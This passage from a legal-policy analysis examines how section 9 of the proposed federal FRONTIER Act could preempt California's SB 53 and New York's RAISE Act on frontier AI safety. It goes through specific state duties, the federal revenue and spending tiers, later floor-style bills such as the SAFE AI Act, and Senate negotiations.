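That reading would probably preserve less of the state laws than it seems to. A report to New York is still a second report, and the bill defines the subject as reporting "to any State", so a company could argue that the extra recipient is a new obligation. In *Gobeille*, Vermont argued that sending the data was easy, but that did not save its reporting law. The bill's wording also weakens the reading, because the drafters did not use Congress's familiar formula for barring requirements "in addition to" or "different from" federal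 ones.

A judge could also compare the obligation a state imposes with the law that existed before the state acted. On this reading, any statute that creates a duty imposes a new obligation, so SB 53, which did so in 2025, would be preempted. The word "new" would then exempt only laws that repeat duties companies already had, such as a statute confirming that fraud law applies to claims about AI safety.

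This last reading is slightly more likely to prevail than the others. It follows ordinary English usage and fits the sponsors' stated purpose, but it leaves "new" with very little effect. California's reading gives the word a real function and is the state's best argument against section 9 as a whole. But if the readings were equally plausible, California could not count on a presumption against preemption to prevail. Congress could settle the dispute by deleting "new" or adding a date.

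Even if California won, it could not add new obligations to its law. If the legislature later lowered the 10^26 threshold, the newly covered companies would have new obligations under any reading of the federal law. New York would have a similar problem with rules its regulator wrote after the federal law took effect, even though the existing RAISE Act authorizes the regulator to write them.

### Duties at the edge of the subject areas

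If the word "new" does not exempt the state laws, each duty they impose must be checked against section 9's subject areas. The results differ from those under the earlier proposals because section 9 is organized by disclosure, auditing and reporting rather than by the stage at which a company does something to a model.

#### Following a framework

SB 53's duty to follow a published framework is more likely to survive this clause than either of the earlier ones. Following a safety plan is not disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. The drafters also knew how to describe the duty, because section 4 of the bill requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but section 9 mentions only the disclosure of frameworks.

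A company could reply that section 4's heading, "Transparency and reporting", suggests that the drafters thought of compliance as part of transparency. It could also cite the auditing area, which includes an outsider's assessment of whether a developer has complied with requirements on catastrophic risk, and argue that an attorney general who investigates a broken safety promise is making such an assessment. That argument stretches the text, because the surrounding words, such as "audit", "certification" and "attestation", describe the work of independent reviewers rather than prosecutors, and section 9 bars obligations on developers, not investigations of them.

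The company has a stronger argument based on the bill's own enforcement system. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and then sue over violations of section 4, including a company's failure to follow its framework. But they would normally have to notify the federal government first, and a federal suit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. If California could sue over the same conduct under SB 53, it could avoid those limits. A court might find that such a suit obstructed the federal scheme, even if section 9 did not expressly preempt the duty.

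The duty to follow a framework might also survive in law but be hard to enforce. If a court blocked the duty to publish the framework but kept the duty to follow it, California would have no routine way to see the document it was enforcing. Federal law would still require the company to publish a framework, but that framework would have to meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, not California's, and SB 53's duty applies to the framework that California requires.

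#### Whistleblower protection

When an employee reports a danger, the employee makes the disclosure, so a rule against firing that employee is not an obligation about disclosure "by a developer". California's protections for these employees should mostly survive, as they probably would have under the earlier clauses.

The monthly updates that a large frontier developer owes an employee who has made a report are less secure from preemption. They could be disclosures to an "other person" about how the company manages catastrophic risk, which would put them within the transparency area. California could argue that the updates are part of a fair complaints process, and that the clause is about informing the public and regulators. The drafters probably intended the clause that way, but "other person" could include an employee.

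If a court blocked any of these protections, federal law would not replace them. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations.

#### Ownership statements

New York's ownership statement seems to fall outside the transparency area because it covers who owns a company, not catastrophic risk. New York could add that a list of names and addresses is not a "substantive" obligation.

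The auditing area could cover New York's filing rule, because it includes requirements that a developer obtain "registration" or other approval as a condition of developing or releasing a model. New York forbids companies to develop or deploy frontier models without a current filing. The FRONTIER Act has an almost identical federal rule, with a penalty of $10,000 a day, under the heading "Registration and disclosure". A company could argue from that heading that the drafters regarded such filings as registration.

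New York's best argument in reply is that the auditing area covers registration only if the requirement "relates to the mitigation of catastrophic risks". A record of a company's owners helps the state find someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't reduce any risk directly. New York is probably right about the statement itself. Its argument is weaker for the ban on developing or deploying a model without a statement, because the ban makes registration a condition of the activities section 9 lists.

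#### Basic facts about a model

Section 9 covers a disclosure of a model's characteristics only "where the disclosure relates to" catastrophic risk. Some items in a transparency report, such as a model's supported languages, have no obvious relation to that risk, so Section 9 does not appear to cover them.

A challenger would treat SB 53's transparency report as one disclosure and argue that its overall purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's own transparency report supports this view, because it combines release dates and languages with risk assessments. But SB 53 is severable, and a judge could easily separate the items. California could then still require the basic facts, but it would gain little, since companies already publish most of them and federal law would require them too.

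Intended uses and restrictions are harder to classify. If a company forbids customers from using its model for work with dangerous viruses, the restriction describes the product and also reduces a catastrophic risk. Whether the clause covers the same line in a report could depend on the model.

#### Misleading statements

The state bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk limit what a company may say in its disclosures, though they do not require it to disclose anything. The phrase "with respect to" is probably broad enough to cover such limits. The bans also target AI developers, so they would not qualify as generally applicable laws.

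The replacement federal ban is narrower. It applies only to statements that a company makes "knowingly" in its transparency reports. It would not cover an executive who gave a false account of a model's risks in an interview. For that, California would have to rely on its general consumer protection law, which the exceptions preserve.

### The federal tiers

The federal duties depend on a company's size as well as its models. Any frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer would also need a framework, an annual outside audit of whether it followed that framework, and a registration statement. A developer is large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

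The top tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending, again over 36 months. Companies in this tier would need a federally licensed organization to continually assess whether their safety measures were adequate and to report at least every six months.

The bill's use of spending as a criterion brings it closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by what they invest in research and development. But the computing threshold still applies first, as the table shows for the three companies from the earlier example. The table assumes that each company's annual revenue stayed the same for three years. It gives two cases for Company B because the company's tier depends on spending that the state laws do not measure.

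| Company | AI development spending over 36 months (assumed) | Tier under the FRONTIER Act | Status under SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $12 billion annual revenue, model trained with 2×10^26 operations | $15 billion | Very large frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| B: $80 million annual revenue, model trained with 2×10^26 operations | $600 million | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
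| B, spending more | $1.2 billion | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| C: $12 billion annual revenue, largest model trained with 6×10^25 operations | $15 billion | None | None |

Company A would have heavier duties under the federal bill than it has now. California does not require an outside audit, and no state official judges whether A's safeguards are good enough. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend A's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Theft of model weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

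Company B would also have more duties under the FRONTIER Act than under California law if it spent $1.2 billion, because its revenue is too low for California to require a framework. The Act is therefore hard to describe simply as a weaker law replacing a stronger one.

Company C has no duties under either system. Today California could respond by lowering its threshold, but section 9 would stop it from doing so for disclosure, audits or incident reports. The same is true of A's new flagship, trained with only 5×10^25 operations, because A's federal framework would cover only its frontier models.

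The July text also defines affiliates oddly, as companies that control one another "through an intermediary". If A bought B without a holding company in between, B could argue that A was not its affiliate and that A's revenue and spending did not count toward B's tier. A court might refuse to read the definition so literally. California's rule doesn't raise this problem as clearly.

The timing of the duties creates a more serious gap. Section 9 would take effect on enactment, but the bill's framework duty would not begin until at least a year later. If section 9 preempted SB 53's framework duty, large developers could go at least a year without an enforceable duty to publish a framework. The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. Section 9 has no expiry date, whereas the June clause would have lasted three years.

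### The November revisions and the SAFE AI Act

On November 19, 2026, Trahan announced revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stronger standards. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a different bill, the SAFE AI Act. Its federal rules would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for her state and others to set their own safeguards.

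The three representatives published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4 that the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would not preempt stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

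Trahan's revisions almost completely reverse the FRONTIER Act's original approach. In July, the bill's sponsors named SB 53 as a target and promised companies one national standard. But the revisions do not by themselves change H.R. 9925 as introduced, and a committee could still take up the July text.

A federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, would make most of the argument about models, development and developers unnecessary. California would have to show that SB 53 is at least as strong as the federal rule. That is usually easier than showing that SB 53 regulates a company rather than a product, though it isn't always simple.

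If a federal floor preserved only "stronger" state rules, a company might argue that California's rule on incident reports did not qualify. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours. California's rule also excludes thefts of model weights that injure nobody, which the federal rule would include. The argument would gain the company little, because a company that met the federal deadline could send California the same report well before the state deadline.

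The harder cases involve state rules that differ from federal ones without being clearly stronger. New York requires a company to describe its safety practices "in detail". A federal rule might set minimum contents for the same document but allow a shorter account. A judge would have to decide whether requiring more detail made New York's rule more protective. Drafters could avoid the problem by preserving any state law that a company can obey along with the federal one.

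A federal floor also leaves open the risk of implied preemption, the problem in the 2000 car-safety case, unless Congress addresses it. A court might find implied preemption if a federal agency licensed a model and a state then tried to block that model for reasons the agency had considered and rejected. California does not approve or reject models under SB 53, so the risk is greater for a future state law that revives SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models.

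### The Senate talks

Senate leaders were considering the opposite approach in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. The bill would create a duty of care, requiring AI developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

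The report relied on two Senate aides, a person familiar with the talks and a lobbyist involved in them. The negotiators had published no text, so "override" could mean anything from the broad 2025 moratorium to a clause like section 9. The difference would matter a great deal to California, because most of SB 53's reporting duties would probably remain in force without an express clause that reached them. Those duties do not contradict a duty of care, which concerns how companies design products.

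On September 16, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, urged senators to set strong federal minimum standards and let states add to them. They wrote that Congress should not trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards". That objection would have less force against a bill that let the federal government block dangerous models, a power SB 53 does not give California. But states would still lose the ability to respond if the federal government chose not to use that power.

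The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed, including H.R. 9925, expires then. Democrats then take control of both chambers, so Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the committee. A Senate deal that preempted SB 53 would have to pass within weeks or would need the new majority's support.
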